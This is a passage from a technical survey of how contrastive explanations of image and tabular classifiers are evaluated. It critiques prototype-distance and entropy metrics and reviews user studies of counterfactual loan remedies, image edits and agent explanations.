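Schlinge and colleagues trained each model four times on different splits of the data. For each test photograph, they compared only the five prototypes with the highest similarity scores, because a user would see only a few.

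Let $a_i(x)$ be the similarity map of prototype $i$ for photograph $x$, with one value for each of the 7 × 7 cells. The *location change* between two prototypes is the number of steps, across and down, between their best-matching cells:

$$\text{location change} = \big\lVert \arg\max a_i(x) - \arg\max a_j(x) \big\rVert_1 .$$

A second measure compares the whole area where each prototype matches well. The program scales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the cells above 0.5. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the two sets of cells that remain,

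$$\text{separation} = 1 - \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}.$$

Two prototypes that cover six cells each and share three of them have a separation of $1 - 3/9$, or 67%.

The other measures use the model's internal numbers. Each prototype $p$ is a list of numbers, or *vector*, and the *cosine distance* between two of them is

$$d_{\cos}(p,q) = 1 - \frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

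It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Let $P$ be the set of all the prototypes and $P_k$ the ones that appear among the top five for photographs of class $k$. With $K$ classes, the average distances within and across classes are

$$\text{within} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|P_k|(|P_k|-1)}\sum_{\substack{p,q\in P_k\\ p\neq q}} d_{\cos}(p,q),$$

$$\text{across} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|P_k|\,|P\setminus P_k|}\sum_{p\in P_k}\ \sum_{q\in P\setminus P_k} d_{\cos}(p,q).$$

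Schlinge and colleagues compute the same averages for the image patches that best match the prototypes, because PIP-Net has no explicit prototype vectors. The last measure, *entropy*, describes how a prototype's similarity scores are spread over the test photographs.

The first version of the paper gives these averages for the birds. Higher is better for every measure except entropy.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
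|---|---|---|---|
| Location change, in cells | 1.95 | 0.71 | 3.99 |
| Separation | 40% | 16% | 100% |
| Prototype distance within a class | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Prototype distance across classes | 0.01 | 0.00 | – |
| Patch distance within a class | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Patch distance across classes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

A version of ProtoPNet that tries to remove background prototypes scored almost the same as the original. PIP-Net also had the best location scores on the cars and NICO datasets.

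### Place, noise and design

If two prototypes matched cells chosen at random from a 7 × 7 grid, they would be $(7^2-1)/(3\times 7) \approx 2.3$ steps apart in each direction on average, or about 4.6 in total. This is more than PIP-Net's 3.99, so a bigger location change can't always be better. PIP-Net's figure may be lower partly because a bird seldom fills the frame, so its parts are closer together than random cells.

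The distance between prototypes also means little if their locations in the image are unstable. Schlinge and colleagues measured this stability separately. They altered the photographs slightly, for example by adding noise and changing the brightness, and recorded how far each prototype's best match moved.

| Dataset | Measure, in cells | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Between two prototypes | 1.95 | 0.71 | 3.99 |
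| | Shift of one prototype | 1.20 | 2.64 | 0.05 |
| Cars | Between two prototypes | 2.02 | 1.69 | 4.00 |
| | Shift of one prototype | 0.79 | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| NICO | Between two prototypes | 1.56 | 1.46 | 3.86 |
| | Shift of one prototype | 1.83 | 1.43 | 0.02 |

In the bird photographs, ProtoPool's top five prototypes match almost the same spot, and a slight change to the image moves that spot by more than two cells, so telling a user that such a prototype represents a beak would be risky. PIP-Net's prototypes hardly move, so the distances between them are at least reliable.

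PIP-Net's perfect separation results largely from its design, because the prototypes' values in each cell add up to 1. If two prototypes each reach a value of 1 somewhere in the photograph, they overlap only where both exceed 0.5 in the same cell, which would push the total above 1. Its patch distances have a similar cause. If each patch belongs entirely to one prototype, patches of different prototypes have vectors at right angles, so their distance is exactly 1. The average distance across classes is slightly lower, probably because some species share prototypes.

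Turbé and colleagues scored this same model at zero for target sensitivity on FunnyBirds. The two results are compatible because a model can find its prototypes in separate places and still give two species the same explanation, or no explanation.

Location change also varies with the task. On AwA2, ProtoPNet's prototypes were 3.86 cells apart, about twice as far as on the birds. That makes sense if the model has to find several attributes in one photograph, since an animal's stripes and hooves are in different places. The greater distance doesn't mean that ProtoPNet is better at contrasting classes on AwA2.

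Prototypes that mark separate places also don't necessarily have a clear meaning. Schlinge and colleagues found that in all three models, the same prototype tended to mark different body parts in different photographs, and PIP-Net was only slightly better than the others. The PIP-Net paper reported much higher agreement, but it counted only the ten best matches for each prototype and used a finer grid.

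### Distances near zero

Schlinge and colleagues conclude from the cosine distances that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool didn't learn a reasonable distinction between their prototypes, though they add that the models must learn the contrast between classes in some other way. ProtoPNet's prototypes on the cars are only 0.02 apart across classes, but it classifies 83% of the cars correctly.

One possible explanation is that ProtoPNet compares prototypes and patches by squared Euclidean distance, which, unlike cosine distance, depends on the vectors' length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, but their squared Euclidean distance is 25. ProtoPNet would give this pair a similarity of about 0.04, compared with 9.2 for a perfect match. A contrastivity score should use the same distance as the model. Otherwise, it may rate prototypes as identical when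 they are far apart by the model's distance.

### An entropy that ignores the labels

Schlinge and colleagues use entropy to measure how well a prototype discriminates between classes. They divide its similarity scores by the highest one, sort them into ten bins, and compute

$$H = -\sum_{u=1}^{10} h_u \log h_u,$$

where $h_u$ is the share of photographs in bin $u$. Low entropy is supposed to mean that only the intended class comes close to the prototype.

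The formula doesn't include the classes, however, so shuffling the labels wouldn't change its value. The table shows the problem for 200 equally common species, using natural logarithms. The last column gives the entropy minus the average entropy within each species, which measures how much information the prototype's score gives about the species.

| When the prototype responds strongly | Entropy | Information about the species |
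|---|---|---|
| To every photograph | 0 | 0 |
| To a random 0.5% of photographs | 0.03 | 0 |
| To all photographs of one species | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| To all photographs of half the species | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Entropy is best for a prototype that responds equally to everything, which gives no information about the species, and worst for one that divides the species in half, which gives the most. Eight prototypes that each split the species in half in a different way could separate up to 256 species, much as the nodes of a ProtoTree do.

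Schlinge and colleagues expected prototypes shared between classes to vary more, and were surprised that PIP-Net's prototypes had the lowest entropy on every dataset. PIP-Net's design may be responsible here too, because it pushes each prototype's score towards 0 or 1. Most scores therefore fall in the outermost bins, whether or not they depend on the class.

### Distance in latent space

Monke and colleagues define contrastivity entirely by distance. Their benchmark, ProtoScore, is for models whose prototypes are whole examples rather than parts, and they tested it mostly on recordings over time, such as heartbeats and engine noise. These models turn each recording into a short list of numbers, called its position in *latent space*, and can turn a position back into a recording. For $M$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the contrastivity score is their average distance in that space:

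$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert_2 .$$

The formula treats pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes alike. For example, suppose a latent space has one dimension and each of two classes has two prototypes.

| | Sparrow positions | Finch positions | Average, all pairs | Average, across classes | Closest sparrow and finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
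| Set A | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 6.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Set B | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |

In set A, every sparrow prototype has an identical finch prototype, so the prototypes offer no contrast. Set A still scores twice as high as set B, where the classes are clearly separated. Averaging only across classes, as QuanProto does, gives the two sets the same score. Of the three measures, only the distance between the closest sparrow and finch prototypes reveals the problem.

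ProtoScore also excludes methods that deliberately place prototypes near the decision boundary, because Monke and colleagues want prototypes to represent the whole dataset. But someone who asks "why not a finch?" may learn more from a finch that looks almost like a sparrow than from a typical one.

The results are another reason for caution. Monke and colleagues measured *correctness* as the share of examples for which the model makes the same prediction as for the matching prototype. The table compares the MAP method after one and after fifty rounds of training.

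| Dataset | Rounds of training | Contrastivity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensor signals | 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | 50 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Engine noise (FordB) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| | 50 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

On the simulated signals, contrastivity fell by more than half while the prototypes came to match the model's predictions almost perfectly. On the engine noise, contrastivity rose although the prototypes matched the predictions only about half the time. Someone who chose a model by contrastivity would pick the less accurate prototypes on both datasets.

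ProtoScore's total, which averages nine properties, hides this change. For the simulated signals, the nine scores average 0.75 after one round and 0.76 after fifty. (The published table gives 0.78 for the first of these, which doesn't match its own entries.)

### Can a user see the difference?

Monke and colleagues suggest that people exploring data might prioritise contrastivity because it makes the distinction between classes easier to see. This assumes that a large distance in latent space looks like a large difference to a person.

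The units of latent space are arbitrary. A programmer could multiply every position by ten and have the rest of the model divide by ten. The model would make the same predictions and produce the same prototypes, but the distances between the prototypes would be ten times as large. ProtoScore's formula has no upper limit, yet Monke and colleagues say all their scores lie between 0 and 1, so ProtoScore presumably corrects for scale somehow.

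Correcting the overall scale isn't enough if the network exaggerates some differences and shrinks others. In an experiment Nauta and Seifert describe, researchers compressed images or added noise too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet's similarity scores dropped drastically. The images had moved a long way in latent space without looking any different. Training the model on altered images reduced the problem but made it less accurate.

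Monke and colleagues intend ProtoScore to help choose explanations for user studies, not to replace those studies. One such study could show people pairs of prototypes from different classes, ask them to describe the difference, and check whether they do better when the latent distance is larger. Until someone has done this, a high contrastivity score is evidence that the prototypes differ inside the network, but not that users can see the difference.

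### Explanations trained to pass the test

Researchers can also train a model to do well on these measures. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, divide each photograph into segments and match prototypes to the segments separately. During training, they add a penalty for prototypes of the same class that are close together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \exp\Big(-\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert_2^2\Big),$$

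where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the penalty fades with distance. They then use QuanProto's within-class distance as one of their measures of quality. The overlap isn't complete, because the penalty uses Euclidean distance and the score uses cosine distance. They also replace each prototype with the closest real segment, so the prototypes can't drift away from the data. But a high within-class score would partly reflect what they trained the model to do, and it would again be a sign of variety rather than contrast.

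Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, train explanations to pass a test of target discriminativeness. They leave an image classifier unchanged and add a "speaker" and a "listener", both neural networks. The speaker receives the classifier's internal numbers for an image and produces a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "red beak: yes" and "crest: no". The listener sees only the claims and guesses which class the classifier chose. Training alternates between the two:

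1. The speaker produces several explanations for each image.
2. The program ranks them by how true they are and how well they help the listener.
3. The speaker learns to prefer the explanations that ranked higher.
4. The listener learns to guess the class from the speaker's new explanations.

For an explanation $u$ of an image $x$ that the classifier assigned to class $\hat y$, the ranking depends on

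$$\text{fidelity}(u,x) + \alpha\log P_L(\hat y\mid u), \qquad \text{fidelity}(u,x)=\frac{\text{TP}+\gamma\,\text{TN}}{|u|}.$$

$P_L$ is the probability that the listener gives to the right class, and $\alpha$ is the importance of helping the listener. TP counts the features that the speaker correctly says are present, TN counts those it correctly says are absent, and $|u|$ is the total number of claims. The weight $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A low value can keep the speaker from filling its explanations with easy, true claims about absent features, but it also discourages claims like "no crest", which may be what separates the bird from the foil.

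Teneggi and colleagues tested the method on birds, everyday images and chest X-rays. Explanations trained this way made the listener more accurate than explanations trained for truth alone did, and a study with human readers also found an improvement.

If $\alpha$ is too high, the speaker can gain by saying something false. Suppose one explanation makes four true claims that fit many birds, and the listener gives the right class a probability of 0.05. Another makes three true claims and a false one, and the listener's probability is 0.9. The second loses 0.25 in fidelity but gains $\alpha\log(0.9/0.05)$, or about $2.89\,\alpha$, so it ranks higher whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.09. (At one point the paper writes the sum without the logarithm, which would raise the threshold to 0.29.)

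An explanation with no false claims can still misrepresent the classifier, because "fidelity" here means that the claims are true of the *image*. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the speaker could say "pointed ears, thick fur, curled tail". Every claim is true and the listener correctly guesses "husky", so the explanation scores well on both terms. But it would wrongly lead a user to expect the classifier to recognise a husky on grass.

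The speaker and listener might also develop a private code. If the speaker mentioned wing colour only for sparrows, the listener could learn that any mention of wing colour means "sparrow", whatever the colour. A person who didn't know the code would learn much less from the claims. Testing with a new listener would expose the code, provided that this listener had never seen the speaker's explanations and had learned what the claims mean from another source, such as descriptions written by people.

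A new listener wouldn't notice that the explanation leaves out the snow, because its claims about the husky correctly identify a husky. To find that error, the experimenter has to change the image and run the classifier again. If the classifier still answers "husky" when the ears are hidden but changes its answer when the snow is replaced with grass, the explanation identified the right class but gave the wrong reasons for the classifier's answer.

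## What experiments with people show

A program can compute most of the measures described so far without anyone reading an explanation. Experiments with people can show whether those measures matter to the people who receive the explanations, but the results depend on what the experimenter asks. Some studies measure *preference*, which is the explanation people choose, rate highly or say they trust. Others measure *effectiveness*, which is whether the explanation improves something the experimenter can check, such as how well people predict the model's output or how often they make the right decision. Our loan applicant might like a short answer about her income and still not know what the bank would decide if she paid off her debt.

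### Do people choose the smallest change?

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* began with a pilot study of 20 crowd workers, who each read 20 imaginary loan refusals. Every refusal came with two ways to get the loan. One had the shorter distance by the range-scaled $L_1$ formula from the loan example. The other was easier by a measure that weighted each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change.

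The participants chose the option with the lower weighted cost only 36% of the time, so they chose the closer one about 64% of the time. They chose the sparser option in about 69% of cases. The researchers present these figures as evidence that distance and sparsity fail to predict people's choices. Both measures did miss about a third of the choices, but the researchers' own weights were less accurate than random guessing. The figures also don't show how well distance predicts choices in general, because the researchers left out every pair in which one option was better on both distance and weighted cost.

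The participants' comments help explain why the weights did so badly. One said they would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, though the researchers had assumed the smaller loan was easier. Another ranked improving their credit score as the second easiest of five changes, while a third ranked it as the hardest, so no single set of weights could fit both.

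### Weights learned from each person

The main study therefore estimated a separate set of weights for each participant. It recruited people through student mailing lists, personal contacts and social media, and 41 of them completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first interview, they imagined 25 loan refusals and chose between two remedies for each. The researchers fitted a *Bradley–Terry model* to each person's choices. This model gives every feature $i$ a strength $\beta_i$, such that the person prefers changing feature $i$ to changing feature $j$ with probability

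$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

The weight of a feature is then $-\beta_i$, so features that the person readily changes get low weights.

In the second interview, participants saw 15 new pairs. In each pair, one option was closer by plain distance and the other was closer by the participant's own weights. Participants chose the option closer by their own weights 80.2% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 chose it less than half the time. This is good evidence because the weights came from a different set of choices. With a common set of weights, most participants had agreed with the weighted distance only 40% to 60% of the time.

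It is less clear how much of the gain comes from using personal weights, because the common weights came from rankings in the pilot, not from the 41 participants' own choices. A fairer comparison would fit one set of weights to all the participants' choices in the first interview and measure how much the personal weights add in the second.

The programmer also has to choose what constant, if any, to add when converting strengths to weights. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the model's predictions about which feature a person prefers to change, but it can change which remedy is chosen. Suppose one remedy cuts the loan amount by 0.3 of its range and another raises income by 0.2 of its range. With weights of 1 for the loan amount and 3 for income, the weighted distances are 0.3 and 0.6, so the smaller loan is chosen. Adding 8 to both weights changes the distances to 2.7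 and 2.2, so the higher income is chosen. With a large constant, the choice depends mostly on unweighted distance.

The researchers also looked for limits on what people would accept. In nine scenarios, an interviewer made the participant's chosen remedy harder step by step, for example by raising the required monthly income from $5,500 to $6,000 and then $6,500, until the participant switched or rejected both options. One person refused any remedy that needed a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises above 20%, because they would require a new job. People treat a change as impossible past some point, and a measure of difficulty that grows smoothly with the size of the change doesn't capture this.

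Participants split almost evenly between exact and rounded versions of the same change, such as an income of $5,257.29 or $5,500.

The researchers used these results to build a two-stage model of how people choose. It discards any remedy that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest personal cost. They report that it predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84.4%. This is weaker evidence than the 80.2%, because the researchers designed the model after seeing the same data, as they acknowledge. In all 32 cases, both remedies fell within the person's limits, so the figure tests only the second stage. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also claim a 34% improvement over plain distance, but that compares these cases with the pilot, which had different people and pairs.

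### What makes an answer satisfying

When people choose between two remedies, their choice shows which one they want but not why. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 206 people, 196 of whom remained after checks for careless answers. Each person read 30 counterfactual explanations and rated each one for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. One explanation was that a divorced 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

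The researchers then used the seven ratings to predict satisfaction, which runs from 1 to 6. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction changes when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust that the change would bring the outcome | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
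| Fairness | +0.02 |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Together, the seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The five ratings other than trust and feasibility explained 58%. The formula worked nearly as well on explanations it hadn't been fitted to.

Feasibility here is close to pragmatism, so the result supports considering how hard a change is as well as how big it is. Trust corresponds roughly to validity, but participants could not check whether the change would work, so they could have rated a convincing but false counterfactual highly for trust and satisfaction.

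The ratings don't prove that making a counterfactual more feasible makes people more satisfied. Each person gave all eight ratings of an explanation in one sitting, so someone who liked it may have rated it higher on everything. Five of the qualities were strongly correlated. The formula also can't replace asking people, because it needs their ratings as input.

Complexity appeared to be largely independent of the other qualities, and Domnich and colleagues suggest that more detail need not make people less satisfied. This is hard to judge because the complexity scale ran from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with 0 as the ideal. If people gave a satisfaction of 5 when the complexity was right and 3 when it was wrong in either direction, the best straight line through those points would be flat, and a linear formula would find no effect of complexity. The ratings did show some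 of this pattern, as very satisfied participants mostly rated complexity near 0 and dissatisfied ones used the extremes more often. Measuring the distance from the ideal would give a fairer test.

Other experiments also cast doubt on the formal theorists' assumption that shorter explanations are better. Domnich and colleagues cite work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, and a survey in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. In the pilot with loan refusals, remedies with fewer items did have some appeal, perhaps because each extra item was something else to do.

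### How people edit an image

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make their own counterfactuals rather than judge a program's. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had got wrong. For example, they might ask a student to draw or erase parts of a 5 that the classifier had labelled a 3, to help the program recognise it as a 5. They told half the students to make the smallest changes they could. In a pilot, another five students edited 30 quick drawings of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

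The researchers ran four counterfactual methods on the same images. Min-Edit is the search by Wachter and colleagues, and CEM combines small changes with an autoencoder. VLK also pulls the image towards typical examples of the foil class, and Revise searches a compressed version of the data. The students changed the digits more than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK did, even when they tried to change as little as possible. The methods altered a few scattered pixels, while the students added whole parts, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the classifier had mistaken for a mushroom.

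Three of the other measures for the digits give mixed results. The first is the classifier's average confidence in the correct digit. The second is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the edited images, compared with that of one trained on typical digits. The third measures whether an edited image lies in a dense part of the data. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Source of the edit | Confidence | Value as training examples | Density |
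|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 42.7% | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 43.2% | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 49.3% | 0.08 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 45.8% | 0.32 |
| Students | 0.94 | 50.1% | 0.06 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people's counterfactuals resemble typical members of the foil class. The classifier assigned the students' edits to the foil class with clearly the highest confidence, but VLK came very close to the students on the second measure, and both VLK and Revise did better on density. The students' images were the most similar to typical examples on a separate measure of how the classifier's internal gradients respond.

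For these comparisons, the researchers averaged all the students' edits of an image into one picture. Averaging can't have exaggerated the distance from the original, because the averaged picture is never further from it than the individual edits are on average. But it could make the result look more typical, since the quirks of individual students cancel out.

The students also couldn't test their edits on the classifier. Someone who doesn't know where the decision changes has good reason to draw an unmistakable 5. Similarly, when the language models were asked for any counterfactual to a cheap house, they described a mansion. The experiment shows what people draw when they want to be sure of a new answer, but it doesn't establish that they would rather *receive* a large edit or would learn more from one.

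Direct comparisons of machine-made counterfactuals have given mixed results. In the studies that Delaney and colleagues review, Förster and colleagues found that people rated counterfactuals from their own method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter and colleagues' search method. Kuhl and colleagues compared methods that did and didn't favour dense regions of the data, and found no evidence that people could tell them apart, so some measurable gains in plausibility may be too small for people to notice.

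### Does naming the foil help?

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured length, preference and effectiveness separately. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from its beliefs, its goals ("desires") and the plans it has committed to ("intentions"). For example, such an agent might pick up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six items: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had a card, a card was available, a colleague with a coffee machine was out, it preferred its own card, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An explanation of why it took its own card rather than a colleague's has only two of these items, that it had a card and that it preferred its own.

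Naming a foil here filters items out of the full explanation, so the contrastive answer is shorter by design. Winikoff generated 1,000 random plans to find out how much shorter. Once the full explanation had more than ten items, the typical contrastive explanation got no longer.

Winikoff analysed answers from 104 participants, who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. The two groups that got explanations rated them similarly for quality and level of detail. All participants later saw both kinds side by side for six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two.

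One of the scenarios where the full answer did better shows how a foil can fail to match the reader's question. The contrastive answer explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. A reader who wondered why the robot flipped it *then* would have found the answer irrelevant. Winikoff suggests letting users state the foil themselves.

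Trust showed a clearer difference. The table gives the median scores out of 5:

| System | Contrastive | Full | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The paper reports the two medians for full explanations in opposite orders in two places. Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but not significantly more than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none.

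The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants who got contrastive answers said they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, and six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. Winikoff also removed 27 people whose answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed, so the results on trust leave out about a fifth of those who passed the attention checks.

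Winikoff calls trust, understanding and confidence measures of effectiveness, but all three were self-reported. Participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do next. Higher trust is a good result if the system deserves it, as both systems here did. An experiment would have to include a system that makes mistakes to test whether contrastive answers help people trust a system only when they should.

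Winikoff also describes a study by Omeiza and colleagues that came closer to testing this. It found that contrastive explanations of self-driving cars did not significantly improve understanding, but people who received them were better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Contrasting examples may not help people when there is no single clear foil. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people make quick drawings for a classifier to identify. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, showing people examples of the object they had meant to draw improved their ratings of how well they understood the system, but showing them examples of other objects did not. Delaney and colleagues point out that people could see examples from three different classes at once, so it was unclear which contrast they were meant to notice.

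### Reasons or remedies

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations in "smart" homes and offices, where fixed rules control lights, doors and blinds. To choose a counterfactual, their program discards changes that nobody can make, provided a workable one exists, and ranks the rest by four measures, including the number of changes and how unusual the current state is. If a lamp is on when the user expected it to be off, the explanation might be that it would have been off if the room had been empty.

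They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six puzzling scenes. For each scene, the participant ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation won overall, and "no explanation" generally came last. The participants then rated both kinds out of 5:

| | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the language | 4.24 | 2.94 |
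| Usefulness of the content | 3.53 | 3.65 |

The difference in content is too small to mean much with 17 people. The difference in language may come partly from the template that produced the counterfactuals, and clearer wording might have removed much of it. One user, for example, received the explanation that the blinds would have rolled down completely "if the plant lights were not off".

Trapp and colleagues report that people preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something. That makes sense, but six scenes are too few to separate the effects of these circumstances from the effect of how each explanation was worded. In one scene, for example, the causal explanation was only that the speaker was off because no rule had run, while the counterfactual was that it would have been on if no meeting had been taking place. Almost anyone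 would prefer the second, whatever they think of counterfactuals in general.

They also found a stronger preference for counterfactuals that people could act on. (The paper gives a locked meeting room as a scene with an actionable counterfactual and an air conditioner as one without. Its list of explanations suggests the reverse, because the door would have opened after 8:30, while the air conditioner would have stopped if someone had opened a window and left the door open.)

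### Guessing the class from prototypes

People can replace the external classifier in a test of target discriminativeness for prototype models. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people sets of prototypes from models trained on 30 kinds of everyday object and asked them to guess the class. People guessed correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's.

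The comparison is uneven because the two models use prototypes for different jobs. Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class and comes from a training photograph of that class. The ten prototypes for "snowmobile" all show parts of snowmobiles, several of them skis, so the participant only has to recognise the object. Random pieces of the same photographs might have worked nearly as well.

In ProtoTree, classes share prototypes. Every photograph passes through the first node, so the prototype there is part of the explanation for every class and can't identify any of them. The explanations for two classes that branch off at the same final node contain the same prototypes and differ only in whether the model found the last one in the photograph. A person who saw the patches without that information could only guess between the two classes, even if the tree separated them perfectly. Sinhamahapatra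 and colleagues expected ProtoPNet to do better for this reason, as Nauta and Seifert also note.

A fairer test would show people the whole path, with each prototype marked as present or absent, and ask them to choose between the two classes. For ProtoPNet, it would show the prototypes and scores for both the fact and the foil.

High accuracy with a set of prototypes also doesn't mean each one is informative. The same 15 people found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class.

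In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), participants compared 1,104 pairs of individual prototypes from seven methods and chose the more interpretable one in each pair. They chose ProtoTree's over ProtoPNet's 67% of the time. ProtoPNet had done better than ProtoTree in the guessing game and on the PIP-Net paper's body-part measure, though that measure can undervalue a prototype that marks a colour.

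The more recent *ProDG* (2026) generates its prototypes instead of cutting them out of photographs. In its user study, participants saw two sets of generated prototypes, one based on the classes that an existing classifier had responded to most strongly and the other based on random classes. They did significantly better than chance at telling which set to rely on for ImageNet images. As with heatmaps, using random classes makes the test easier than using the runner-up class would.

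### Predicting what the model will do

An experimenter can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. In a *forward simulation* test, people see an input and its explanation and predict the output. In a *counterfactual simulation* test, they see an input, its output and the explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. The second test is closer to what our applicant needs to do when she plans her next application.

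Hase and Bansal ran both tests on a prototype model for text and tables. According to Nauta and Seifert, its explanations were effective in the counterfactual test. The prototypes were complete examples, such as a whole review, so the result may not extend to prototypes that are parts of images. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how well the explanations worked in either test.

*HIVE* (2021) tested part-prototype models on images with lay crowd workers, about 50 in each experiment. In one task, people used the model's explanation to judge whether its prediction was right. With ProtoTree, they were correct 53.6% of the time, and 52.8% in a version where they picked the first step of the tree they disagreed with. Neither result was significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The same people scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree, so the tree itself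 wasn't the obstacle. The problem was the patches, since people's ratings of how similar two patches were had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's similarity scores.

In another task, people predicted the model's output from the explanations. When the model was right, they succeeded 43% of the time with ProtoTree and 48% with Grad-CAM, the best of the four methods. When it was wrong, they succeeded 33% to 36% of the time. They still rated their understanding between "fair" and "good", and they tended to believe a prediction simply because it came with an explanation.

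The experiments in this section therefore measured rather different things:

| Study | What people did | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| *Designing User-Centric Metrics* | Chose between two remedies | Preference |
| Domnich and colleagues | Rated counterfactuals | Satisfaction and its likely sources |
| Delaney and colleagues | Edited images | What people produce themselves |
| Winikoff | Compared and rated explanations | Preference, reported trust and understanding |
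| Trapp and colleagues | Ranked explanations | Preference |
| Sinhamahapatra and colleagues | Guessed the class | Whether prototypes identify the class |
| *HIVE* | Judged and predicted outputs | Understanding and decisions |
| Hase and Bansal | Predicted outputs, rated explanations | Understanding, and whether ratings track it |

Goyal and colleagues' bird lessons also tested performance, though not understanding of the model.

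How much people like an explanation can differ, in either direction, from how well it helps them understand the AI. Van der Waa and colleagues tested a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but didn't help people predict the advice, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found nearly the opposite. Counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably raising their trust or confidence.

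Counterfactuals can improve understanding in some settings. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants practised with an app that classified people as over or under the drink-driving limit, then predicted its output for new cases. Those who had seen counterfactuals did better than those who had seen causal explanations or no explanation. Lucic and colleagues found that people were less accurate at choosing a change that would alter a decision than at predicting a decision from the input, so counterfactuals may take more effort.

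### Imagined refusals and lay readers

Participants in the loan studies did not have to earn the extra income or pay off the debt. They could choose a higher credit score over a smaller loan without any consequences, and someone who urgently needs the money might choose differently. The personal weights predicted what people said they would do in a second imagined situation, which is a weaker test than predicting what they would do after a real refusal. A study that followed refused applicants could record which remedies they attempted, what those remedies required of them and whether the next application succeeded.

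Most participants were crowd workers, students or acquaintances of the researchers, and specialists may want different explanations. When Domnich and colleagues had people rate counterfactuals, groups with different rating habits also differed in their experience of medicine and machine learning. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers tested six background characteristics and neither difference would be significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

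Small studies of experts can't fill the gap. Delaney and colleagues describe one by Akula and colleagues that divided 20 machine learning experts among ten conditions and tested each on five images. The favourable result for its counterfactual method among experts therefore comes from ten answers from two people.

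## What deployed decisions require

The loan refusals in those experiments were imaginary, but the law may require a company to explain why it refused a real applicant. The company then faces the same questions about what a good explanation contains.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

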